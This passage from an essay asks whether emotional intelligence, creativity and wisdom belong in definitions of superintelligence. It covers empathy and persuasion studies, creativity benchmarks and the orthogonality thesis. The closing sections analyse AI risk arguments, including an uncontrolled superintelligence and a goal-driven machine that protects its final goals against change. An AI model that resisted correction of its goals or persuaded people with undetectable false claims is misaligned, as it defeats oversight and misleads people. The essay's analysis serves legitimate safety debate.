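Wenger and colleagues studied that preference. Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving to see their father and finding that he has died. They then chose between a deck of cards labelled "HUMAN" and one labelled "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second, and 62% in the third, which also included happy situations. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher in all three studies.

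The size of the AI's lead depended on which humans it was compared with. When undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, the AI led by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In the third study, crisis responders and online participants whose writing had already been rated highly wrote the human replies, and the lead fell to about 0.2. The choice of comparison group matters as much here as it does for physics or chess. A lead of 0.2 over good human writers falls some way short of being "much smarter than the best human brains" at comforting people.

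Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, and replies that seemed effortful got better ratings. Judging people this way is sensible, because a friend who writes three careful paragraphs has spent time on them. A language model writes them in seconds, so its high ratings for empathy may come partly from a cue that is misleading for machines.

The preference for humans affects the demand for human carers, and so how much care work machines could take over. It seems real but moderate. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI in most of their trials. Participants paid nothing for either option, so their choices don't show how much more anyone would pay for a human nurse or therapist. Waiting time is another sign of how strong the preference is, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, a press report on the study by Rubin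 and colleagues, mentions that participants would wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately.

Suppose patients rate an AI carer's replies higher than human carers' replies when they don't know who wrote them, but ask for a human once they do. The AI would outperform human carers in a blind comparison like GDPval's, but lose to them if the standard were whom patients hire.

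It would be odd to count this loss against the machine's intelligence. If patients want a human carer, no amount of ability will make the machine one, just as no amount of accuracy will make a copy of a painting the original. The AI Impacts survey tells respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. A definition of superintelligence that refers to paid work needs a similar clause, because otherwise a lasting preference for human company could prevent any machine from ever meeting it.

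One could object that patients want someone who really cares about them, which the machine doesn't provide. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry's scepticism about AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person who offers it. A mother's empathy is valuable even if her child doesn't believe it is genuine, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. The argument is meant to defend AI empathy against people's prejudices, but if recipients can be wrong when they dismiss empathy, they can also be wrong when they feel comforted by it.

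A performance definition should rely less on ratings. We can judge a carer's skill better by whether a grieving person sleeps better after a month and has started seeing friends again than by whether a paragraph made them feel "cared for".

### Winning people over with facts

Persuasion can be measured by whether the other person changes their mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough comparison with experts so far. They first released the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

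People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's extra effect |
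|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and could win up to £1,000. Most then came back for coaching, where they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching made them use more facts, but any improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the debating and lay groups did reliably better than the AI.

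The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. In a separate experiment, the canvassers and the AI each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

If persuasion is a social skill, then AI already exceeds experts at one social skill in one medium. The reason seems to have little to do with emotions. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and needed a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number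 of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. (Thirteen is a small number, and the restriction changed speed, length and content all at once, so this is good evidence for the explanation but not proof.)

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These more emotional conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

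The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up. A doctor with this kind of social skill might get patients to take their medicine by overwhelming them with statistics, some of them false. She would be persuasive, but few people would call her good with patients.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

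All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers. Experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than debaters, and a friend or family doctor has trust that no stranger can earn in 14 minutes. Speech would also remove much of the AI's speed advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second.

### Does the definition have to name it?

The psychology paper *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* says AI agents must have emotional intelligence as well as general intelligence, because they are becoming part of everyday life. That is a good reason to build such agents but a weaker reason to change the definition of superintelligence, since we also want AI agents to be honest and cheap, and neither is part of being superintelligent.

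A better argument for including emotional intelligence is that people use their understanding of others in almost everything they do together, from teaching to medicine to raising children. A system without it would fail in many fields for the same reason. If the definition names emotional intelligence, no one can dismiss all these failures as the exceptions that "practically every field" and "most work" allow.

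Others would reply that naming emotional intelligence is redundant because the broad wording already includes it. This seems right for Bostrom's 2014 definition. Friendship, parenting, diplomacy and nursing are surely "domains of interest", and a system that was bad at all of them wouldn't exceed humans in "virtually all" domains.

It is less clear whether emotional intelligence belongs in definitions based on most paid work. The best evidence that it does is *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), in which the economist David Deming showed that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012. The share of jobs that needed a lot of mathematics but little social interaction fell by 3.3 points. The wage advantage of people with good social skills was also much greater in the 2000s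 than in the 1980s and 1990s. So a machine would seem to need social skills to outperform people at most work.

But growth isn't the same as a majority. Let $s$ be the share of all wages that goes to jobs in which a system without social skill would do worse than people. Such a system can cover at most $1-s$ of the wage bill. It fails to do "most" work only if

$$1-s\le\tfrac12,\quad\text{that is,}\quad s\ge\tfrac12$$

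Deming's figures show that jobs of this kind became more common, which suggests that $s$ rose, but they don't show that it has passed one half. They also imply that the same definition required less social skill in 1980 than it does now.

Deming's explanation of the trend creates a further difficulty. In his model, workers specialise and "trade tasks" with each other, and social skill is valuable because it makes this trade easier. A designer who gets on with the engineers can leave the engineering to them. If one AI system did the work of the whole team, much of this trade would disappear, and so would part of the need for social skill, since an agent doesn't need tact to hand a file to a copy of itself. Imas and colleagues report that groups of AI agents also fail through misunderstandings, so some need for coordination would remain.

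Deming also measured social skills rather than emotional intelligence. For occupations, he combined ratings of coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, and only the last is close to the ability model. For individuals, he used indicators such as how sociable people said they were and how many clubs they had joined at school, which are closer to measures of personality. In a later experiment, *Team Players* (2021), Ben Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned people to several teams and found that some consistently made their teams do better than the members' individual skills predicted. These people scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but not on IQ. Emotional perception therefore seems to make human teams more productive, but whether it would do the same for a team of machines is unknown.

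Listing emotional intelligence or social skill separately is therefore redundant in a very broad definition of superintelligence. In a work-based definition, it is doubtful that either is redundant, and more doubtful for emotional intelligence than for social skill.

One could also argue that superintelligence doesn't require emotional intelligence, because a system could surpass humans in science and strategy without it. This is plausible for much of science, since neither the validity of a proof nor the structure of a protein depends on how anyone feels. Whether strategy requires emotional intelligence depends on the task. Chess requires no insight into the opponent's feelings, but a general who can't tell whether the other side is frightened or bluffing has a serious weakness. Even then, a machine might compensate in another way, as the AI persuaders apparently made up for any lack of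 emotional insight by using more facts.

A system that excelled only at science and strategy would be a domain-specific superintelligence, like a chess engine but with a wider range. People who leave emotional intelligence out of the definition may be more interested in danger than in breadth. That is reasonable for their purpose, since a machine that could design a new pathogen would be dangerous even without emotional intelligence. But the omission would make the definition nearly useless to someone who wants to know when machines could take over the work of teachers and nurses.

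Anyone who does want to name such an ability has a reason to prefer Bostrom's older term, "social skill", because it covers whatever a system achieves with people, by any means. "Emotional intelligence" suggests a particular human way of achieving it, and the available tests mostly measure whether someone knows the right answer. But "social skill" is too broad to use alone. As the persuasion experiments show, a system can be superhuman at changing people's minds and untested at keeping a friend, so a definition that uses the term has to specify which skills, and with whom.

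## Does creativity belong in the definition?

Creativity means producing something both new and valuable. Psychologists often call the second condition "appropriateness". A random string of letters is almost certainly new, and a recipe for boiled eggs is useful, but neither is creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people saw a noun and replied with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, common verbs did the reverse, and creative answers fell in between.

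Whether an idea counts as new also depends on who it is new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out alone why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has an idea that is new only in the first sense. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which was trained on so much text that an apparently original idea may come from an obscure paper.

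Boden also described three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within accepted rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue.
- *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves. In the nineteenth century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries that had previously seemed impossible.

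These kinds of creativity aren't grades of quality. Bach's fugues are mostly exploratory, and many people have broken the rules of music without writing anything good.

### Science and self-improvement

Bostrom's 1998 definition mentions scientific creativity but no other kind. In science, the value of an idea depends little on who had it, and other people can often check the idea. A trial can test whether a vaccine prevents a disease, for example, but no experiment can settle whether a poem is good, and readers may care who wrote it. The contrast is imperfect because scientists also disagree about which true results are interesting.

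One argument for requiring scientific creativity starts from Good's idea that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines:

1. To improve on its designers' work, a machine has to find a design that they didn't find.
2. A design that is new and works better is both new and valuable.
3. So a machine that can't create anything can't improve on its designers' work.

This seems right, but it shows only that self-improvement requires creativity. A machine could be far better than people at medicine, law and teaching while human engineers still designed its successors. Whether that machine is a superintelligence depends on whether the definition allows an exception for engineering.

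The argument also doesn't show how much creativity the machine would need. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these give

$$1.5\times 2.5\times 3=11.25$$

so "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. Without any new ideas about algorithms it would still grow 3.75-fold. (Some of that comes from better chips, which somebody has to invent.) They attribute the gains in algorithms largely to many small changes, more than to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

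A machine with only exploratory creativity might therefore improve itself for years by finding one small change after another. Or it might run out of small changes and need an invention as significant as the transformer. The past decade doesn't show which is more likely, because it included both kinds of progress.

### Bricks and unrelated words

Most comparisons of creativity between people and AI models test divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, for example, people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. If the object is a brick, building a house is a typical answer, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one.

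The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A computer represents the meaning of each word as a list of numbers $v_i$, based on the words it tends to appear with. For $N$ words the score is

$$100\left(1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)\right)$$

The cosine is high for words with related meanings, such as "shoes" and "soccer", and lower for less related words, such as "rosemary" and "prickle". The score rises as the cosine falls, so unrelated words score high, and no human judge has to decide what counts as creative.

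Early studies were small, and the models did well in them. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, compared three chatbots with 256 people on the Alternative Uses Task. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on three tasks. People did better in other experiments, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to differences in method.

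The largest comparison is by Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*. They gave the word task to models released between January 2023 and June 2025 and compared their scores with those of 100,000 people. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none scored higher than the average for the more creative half of the people.

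GPT-4 still beat many people in the upper half, though not the best of them. It averaged 85.6 with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) turned up, which was better than 72% of people. That is below the average of the upper half, which lies at about the 79th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve. A definition that requires a system to beat the best human brains needs a comparison with the top tenth or higher, and people in that group were clearly ahead.

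*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports another large comparison, with about 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. People and models both averaged about 79, according to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an account of the work in the university magazine *HKU Bulletin*. But people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, and the models' only from 70 to 85. A company that wanted reliably decent suggestions might therefore prefer the models, while one that wanted a single brilliant idea and could discard the rest would do better with people.

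*A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, apparently a preprint of the study, also reports attempts to make the models more creative. Telling them to answer like Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs lowered their scores. Repeatedly urging them to think more creatively led them to give fake answers.

A more basic problem with the word task is that it measures novelty but not value. Nakajima and colleagues wrote a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary database. When they scored the results using a newer method of representing words, none of the model families scored higher than this program at any temperature. A high score is therefore not enough to show creativity, because random selection can achieve one.

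Nakajima and colleagues then also required the words to be related to a cue. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller model families generally did best on this version, while advanced ones chose more relevant but less varied words. The researchers suspect that training models to be more helpful also makes them more predictable.

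Larger models don't do steadily better on the original task either. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models. With $x$ as the base-10 logarithm of a model's size in billions of parameters, their fitted curve for the baseline model family is

$$66.80+11.37x-2.87x^2$$

The curve peaks near $x=1.98$, or about 96 billion parameters, and then falls. The fall may not be real, because a quadratic curve of this kind has to turn down somewhere, and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates. The test also has little to do with what people want from larger models. Nobody has shown that a system that picks less related words is better at finding new antibiotics.

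### One good answer or many different ones

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its word lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. Each of GPT-4's lists could get a high score even though the same words kept recurring across lists.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that this happens with open-ended questions in general. A model tends to repeat itself, and different models give very similar answers. In the paper's best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

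In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many other images, such as glaciers, candles and calligraphers, were rarer. The answers were therefore concentrated, but not in two groups. This matters in practice because a user may be able to bring out rare images that a model already produces. The researchers found that different prompts made the answers more varied.

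Their main objection was that the original study had no human baseline. Answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look similar even when they express different ideas. A month later, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied a human baseline for 23 open-weight models and 13 languages in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. About three people had answered each question they used.

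| Two answers to the same question | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models vary more than answers from a single model, but they are still more alike than answers from different people, except in Basque, where people's answers were more alike. The models also wrote about four times as much as people, but when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, one model's answers were still more alike than different people's.

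Similarity scores don't show which ideas are missing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) looked at this by counting how many human answers had a close match among the models' answers. If one person suggests using a rope to lasso cows and a model suggests lassoing cattle, the model has covered that person's answer. With the temperature at 1, five open models covered an average of 50% to 55% of the human answers on three tasks. A second, equally large group of people covered about 89%.

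The models missed unusual answers most often. In Harry Potter fan fiction, they tended to miss passages with characters from outside the books' world and passages in fragmentary prose. Each model added to the pool helped less than the one before. All five were fairly small, so newer and larger models may cover more.

A superintelligence may not need to produce varied work. A single novelist also has favourite images, and we can't test her variety by asking the same question fifty times, because she would remember her earlier answers. Comparing one model with many people is reasonable if the worry is that millions of users will all get the same suggestions, but less reasonable if the definition compares the machine with the best individual.

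Variety matters much more under a definition like that of Genewein and colleagues, where the machine has to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Suppose that each approach to an unsolved problem has a probability $p$ of working. If $n$ researchers try independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 100 different approaches to a problem each have an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. The chance stays at 1% if 100 copies of a model all try the same approach. A machine can therefore run more copies of itself than there are researchers in a field and gain little if the copies all produce the same ideas.

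### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang ran two studies that come much closer to scientific creativity. In the first, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises it, more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote project ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether they came from a person or an AI system. The system, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas.

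In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the AI. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
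|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower on every measure afterwards. The final difference isn't statistically significant when each project counts once. It is significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first calculation is safer. The study does establish that scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones.

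A likely explanation for the drop is that reviewers of an untested idea have to guess whether it will work, and the AI was good at writing ideas that sounded as if they would. Poor execution probably wasn't the cause. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully and written equally good code, though those with AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on average.

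Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since, so these scores are poor evidence about the best systems of 2026. But an expert's first impression of an idea is still a weak measure of its value, and most tests of creativity rely on first impressions or something even weaker.

### Mathematical and scientific results in 2026

AI systems now also produce finished results. Genewein and colleagues mention several from the past two years, which differ in who chose the problem, who checked the answer and what kind of creativity was involved.

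Finding faster methods for multiplying matrices is the simplest case. People set the goal, and a computer can check whether a method gives the right product and count its steps. The search takes place within fixed rules, so the creativity is exploratory.

Systems that look for new uses of existing drugs show combinational creativity, because they link a drug with a disease that doctors don't treat with it. People normally choose the disease. An AI system can rank the proposals, but only experiments and trials on patients can show whether a drug works. Until then, a list of promising candidates is unproven, like the untested ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues.

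In mathematics, the systems have worked on problems that people posed but failed to solve. One is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a claim about the limits of quantum computers. The proposed proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof. Genewein and colleagues also mention "candidate refutations" of a central hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain logical puzzles, though a single wrong step would invalidate a refutation.

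The largest batch came from OpenAI, whose AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once in 2026. According to Genewein and colleagues, many but not all of them are formalised in Lean. Mathematicians still have to check the rest before those can be counted as discoveries.

A formally correct proof isn't necessarily creative. One could multiply two random hundred-digit numbers and prove the answer in Lean, and the theorem would be new and true but worthless. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but mathematicians have to decide whether the result is interesting, which may take them years. A proof of a famous conjecture is easily recognized as interesting because people have wanted one for a long time.

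Someone has to read a theorem's proof, not just know the theorem's name, to tell which kind of creativity the proof required. A proof that cleverly combines known methods may be combinational or exploratory. A proof would be transformational if it introduced a concept that changed how mathematicians think about the subject.

In May 2026, the HKU professors whose work *Beating the Bot* describes held that AI couldn't yet create new knowledge. One correct and previously unknown theorem among OpenAI's manuscripts would refute this. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that these systems have shown much more skill at answering questions than at asking them. Scientists often become famous for a question that nobody had thought to ask, whereas the best-known recent problems in mathematics were already available for a machine to find. If "scientific creativity" includes choosing what to study,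 these results are evidence for only part of it.

### Outperforming an artist

Zhuo and colleagues mention that in 2022 *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney, won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair. A machine had in some sense outperformed the human painters, although a person had used it to make the picture and entered the result. But another jury might have chosen differently, and no fact about the picture would show either jury to be wrong.

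One could replace the jury with a majority of readers or viewers, but majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose that three readers rank two novels by people, A and B, and one by a machine, C:

- The first reader prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, so A is the better human novel by majority vote. The machine's novel beats A by two votes to one but loses to B by the same margin, so it outperforms the better human novel but not the worse one. Such cycles may be rare with real readers, but they show that "better than every human artist" may not mean anything definite, even when everyone's taste is clear.

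Automatic measures of creativity avoid disagreements about taste by ignoring it. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that the words in human haikus and film synopses were further apart in meaning than those in GPT-4's, but a reader could still prefer GPT-4's haiku. Judging works one at a time can also hide a loss of variety. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more alike.

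For some works, the author is part of the value. People read Anne Frank's diary partly because a girl really wrote it while she was in hiding. A machine could perhaps write something equally moving, but it would be fiction. A definition can treat this like a patient's preference for a human nurse and ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. It would then compare only the texts. That is fair for a detective story, where most readers want a good plot, but it leaves out most of what matters about a diary.

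A definition that requires superhuman art must specify an audience and a blind comparison, and even then the comparison measures how popular the art is with that audience. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it limits creativity to the scientific kind, though he never gave this as his reason.

### An ability or a description of results

Some people think creativity isn't a separate ability. On this view, a physicist has knowledge, memory, reasoning and judgement, and we call her creative when these produce something new and good. The word can also describe results that no mind produced, such as birds' wings, which were new and extremely useful when they evolved. Burnell and colleagues moved toward this view when they left creativity out of their ten faculties.

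The main evidence on the other side comes from psychology. People who do well on the word task also tend to find more unusual uses for objects and solve more puzzles that require insight, which suggests a common ability that some people have more of than others. But the link may not hold for machines. The random-noun program gets excellent scores on the word task but could not solve a single puzzle. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues don't assume that models get their scores the way people do.

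For machines, it is safer to use "creativity" to describe results, which also suits a definition based on performance. "Exceeds humans in scientific creativity" would then mean that the machine makes more valuable discoveries than the best scientists do, and nobody would have to look for a creative faculty inside it.

Scientific creativity is redundant in Bostrom's 2014 definition, because science, engineering and medicine are clearly domains of interest and a machine can't greatly exceed people in them without discovering anything. But a definition based on most paid work doesn't imply creativity, because researchers and inventors earn only a small share of all wages. A machine could outperform people at most economically valuable work without ever having an original idea. Adding scientific creativity to such a definition would make it much more demanding, especially if the machine also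 had to find its own problems to solve.

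## Do wisdom and decision-making belong in the definition?

A machine that chooses its own problems has to judge which are worth solving. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires "general wisdom", which seems like the right name for this judgment. But he didn't explain the term, and "wisdom" can mean at least three things.

- *Sound judgement under uncertainty.* A farmer has to plant before she knows how much it will rain, so she chooses a mix of crops that will do tolerably well either way.
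- *Awareness of the limits of one's knowledge.* A world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague, because the colleague knows the patient's history better.
- *Choosing good ends.* A lawyer turns down a case she could easily win, because winning it would ruin an innocent family.

A bank robber can have the first two without the last. He might prepare for everything that could go wrong and bring in a locksmith because he knows he doesn't understand safes.

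### What psychologists mean by wisdom

The cardiologist example comes from *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who has developed several accounts of wisdom. The paper treats wisdom as a way of handling problems that analysis can't settle. Some problems involve values that nobody can put on one scale, such as a career abroad and time with a dying parent. Or the decision may change what the person wants, as having a child often does. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes.

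People manage such problems with rules of thumb ("put family first") and with stories about what causes what. But good rules can conflict. The cardiologist could follow "trust your own judgement" or "trust whoever knows more". According to Johnson and colleagues, wisdom also takes metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A wise person looks for missing facts, chooses between conflicting rules, and notices when a rule that usually works would give an absurd result.

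A superintelligence wouldn't need wisdom everywhere that people need it, since enough computing power turns some of these problems into ordinary calculations. It helps much less with chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at $\delta$, doubles every two days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches $\Delta$. The forecast is then useful for

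$$t=2\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\ \text{days}$$

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and no amount of computing puts the career and the dying parent on the same scale. A superintelligence would therefore still face decisions that call for wisdom, and on some of them it might do only slightly better than a sensible person.

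Psychologists disagree about whether wisdom requires good ends. The table is based on the comparison of theories in Johnson and colleagues.

| Account | Judgement | Limits of knowledge | Good ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance Theory (Sternberg, 1998) | Balances interests, and the short and long term | Not listed | Required: the common good and positive ethical values |
| Berlin Wisdom Model (Baltes and Smith, 2008) | Expert knowledge of life and how to deal with it | Managing uncertainty | Not listed; allows for differences in values |
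| Wise Reasoning Model (Grossmann, 2017) | Takes in and combines several perspectives | Intellectual humility | Not listed |
| Common Wisdom Model (Grossmann and colleagues, 2020) | Considers context and long-term effects | Awareness of one's limits | Required: "morally grounded" |

Grossmann's 2017 model describes wisdom as a way of reasoning. His 2020 model, an attempt to find common ground among researchers, adds a moral condition.

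An example in Johnson and colleagues shows the difference the condition makes. A political consultant imagines that his candidate has lost the election, then works out what might have caused the loss. This is a good way to plan, and it works just as well if the candidate would be a terrible leader.

### The orthogonality thesis

The claim that an agent can be intelligent without having good ends is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which came up in the dispute over his 2014 book. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

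Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want.

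The thesis uses "intelligence" in the sense of planning skill, and decision theory has a formula that makes the separation easy to see. An ideal planner chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Greater intelligence means better probabilities and a better search through the possible actions. The goal is in $U$, and one can replace "number of paperclips" with "number of patients cured" without changing anything else.

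Bostrom can accept the objection that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be brilliant at getting what he wants, for instance by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays.

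Bostrom treats moral knowledge in the same way. He allows that some moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent could plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. This reply protects the thesis, but it also shows how narrowly the thesis defines "intelligence".

### Ruling out danger by definition

Combining the 1998 definition with an account of wisdom such as Sternberg's gives a surprisingly short argument for the safety of superintelligence:

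1. A superintelligence is much wiser than the best humans.
2. Nobody is wise without pursuing good ends.
3. So every superintelligence pursues good ends.

The argument is valid, but it provides no information about machines. Someone could still build a system that outplans every government on Earth and whose only goal is to make paperclips, but we would have to call it something other than a superintelligence. In the same way, "no medicine ever kills a patient" becomes true if we call anything that kills a patient a poison. The definition could even do harm, since a safety rule for superintelligences wouldn't cover the machine for which a rule was most necessary.

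One solution is to read "general wisdom" as practical judgement only. Bostrom's later work fits this reading fairly well. In his 2014 book, he suggests thinking of wisdom as "the ability to get the important things approximately right". He also points out that a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser, so by then he thought at least one form of superintelligence might lack wisdom. But "the important things" could mean either the facts that a plan depends on, which a paperclip machine would get right, or the choice of what to plan for.

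A third reading, between these two, is that a machine might know which ends are good and advise people brilliantly about them without adopting those ends itself. Many people give their friends excellent advice about marriage but fail to follow it in their own. If a definition concerns what a system can do, such a machine has the ability, even if it doesn't apply it to its own choices.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise an objection much like Fods12's, but against the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their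 view, the first refers to a general intelligence like ours, only greater, while the second refers only to planning skill.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. If it means general intelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human cognition should be able to think about its goal and give it up, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could. That makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. If "intelligence" means only skill at reaching goals, AlphaZero already has a great deal of it, since it plays chess and Go far better than any person. But it has no information about the world beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a system would ever act outside its game and become a threat. They still think that badly designed or badly used AI of this kind could do very significant damage.

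Häggström (2021) replied that the standard argument still holds. The objection seems weakest in moving from being able to reflect on a goal to giving it up. A machine needs some standard for judging its goals, and the obvious one is the goals it already has. A paperclip machine that considers whether to stop wanting paperclips will predict that stopping leads to fewer paperclips, and so decide against it. Bostrom describes this as a reason for almost any agent to protect its final goals. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become more compassionate, or one that changes its goals so that others will trust it.

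Müller and Cannon observe that people often rethink a goal when it conflicts with another. A machine with a single goal never faces such a conflict. Their argument is more convincing for a machine with many competing goals, because it would have to decide which mattered most. Even then, it might not decide in our favour.

Johnson and colleagues offer some evidence that people who reason wisely, in the sense of managing their own thinking well, also tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. They tentatively suggest that the same might be true of wise machines. But all the people in such studies have human emotions and grew up among other humans, so the link may not hold for a machine without those emotions or that upbringing.

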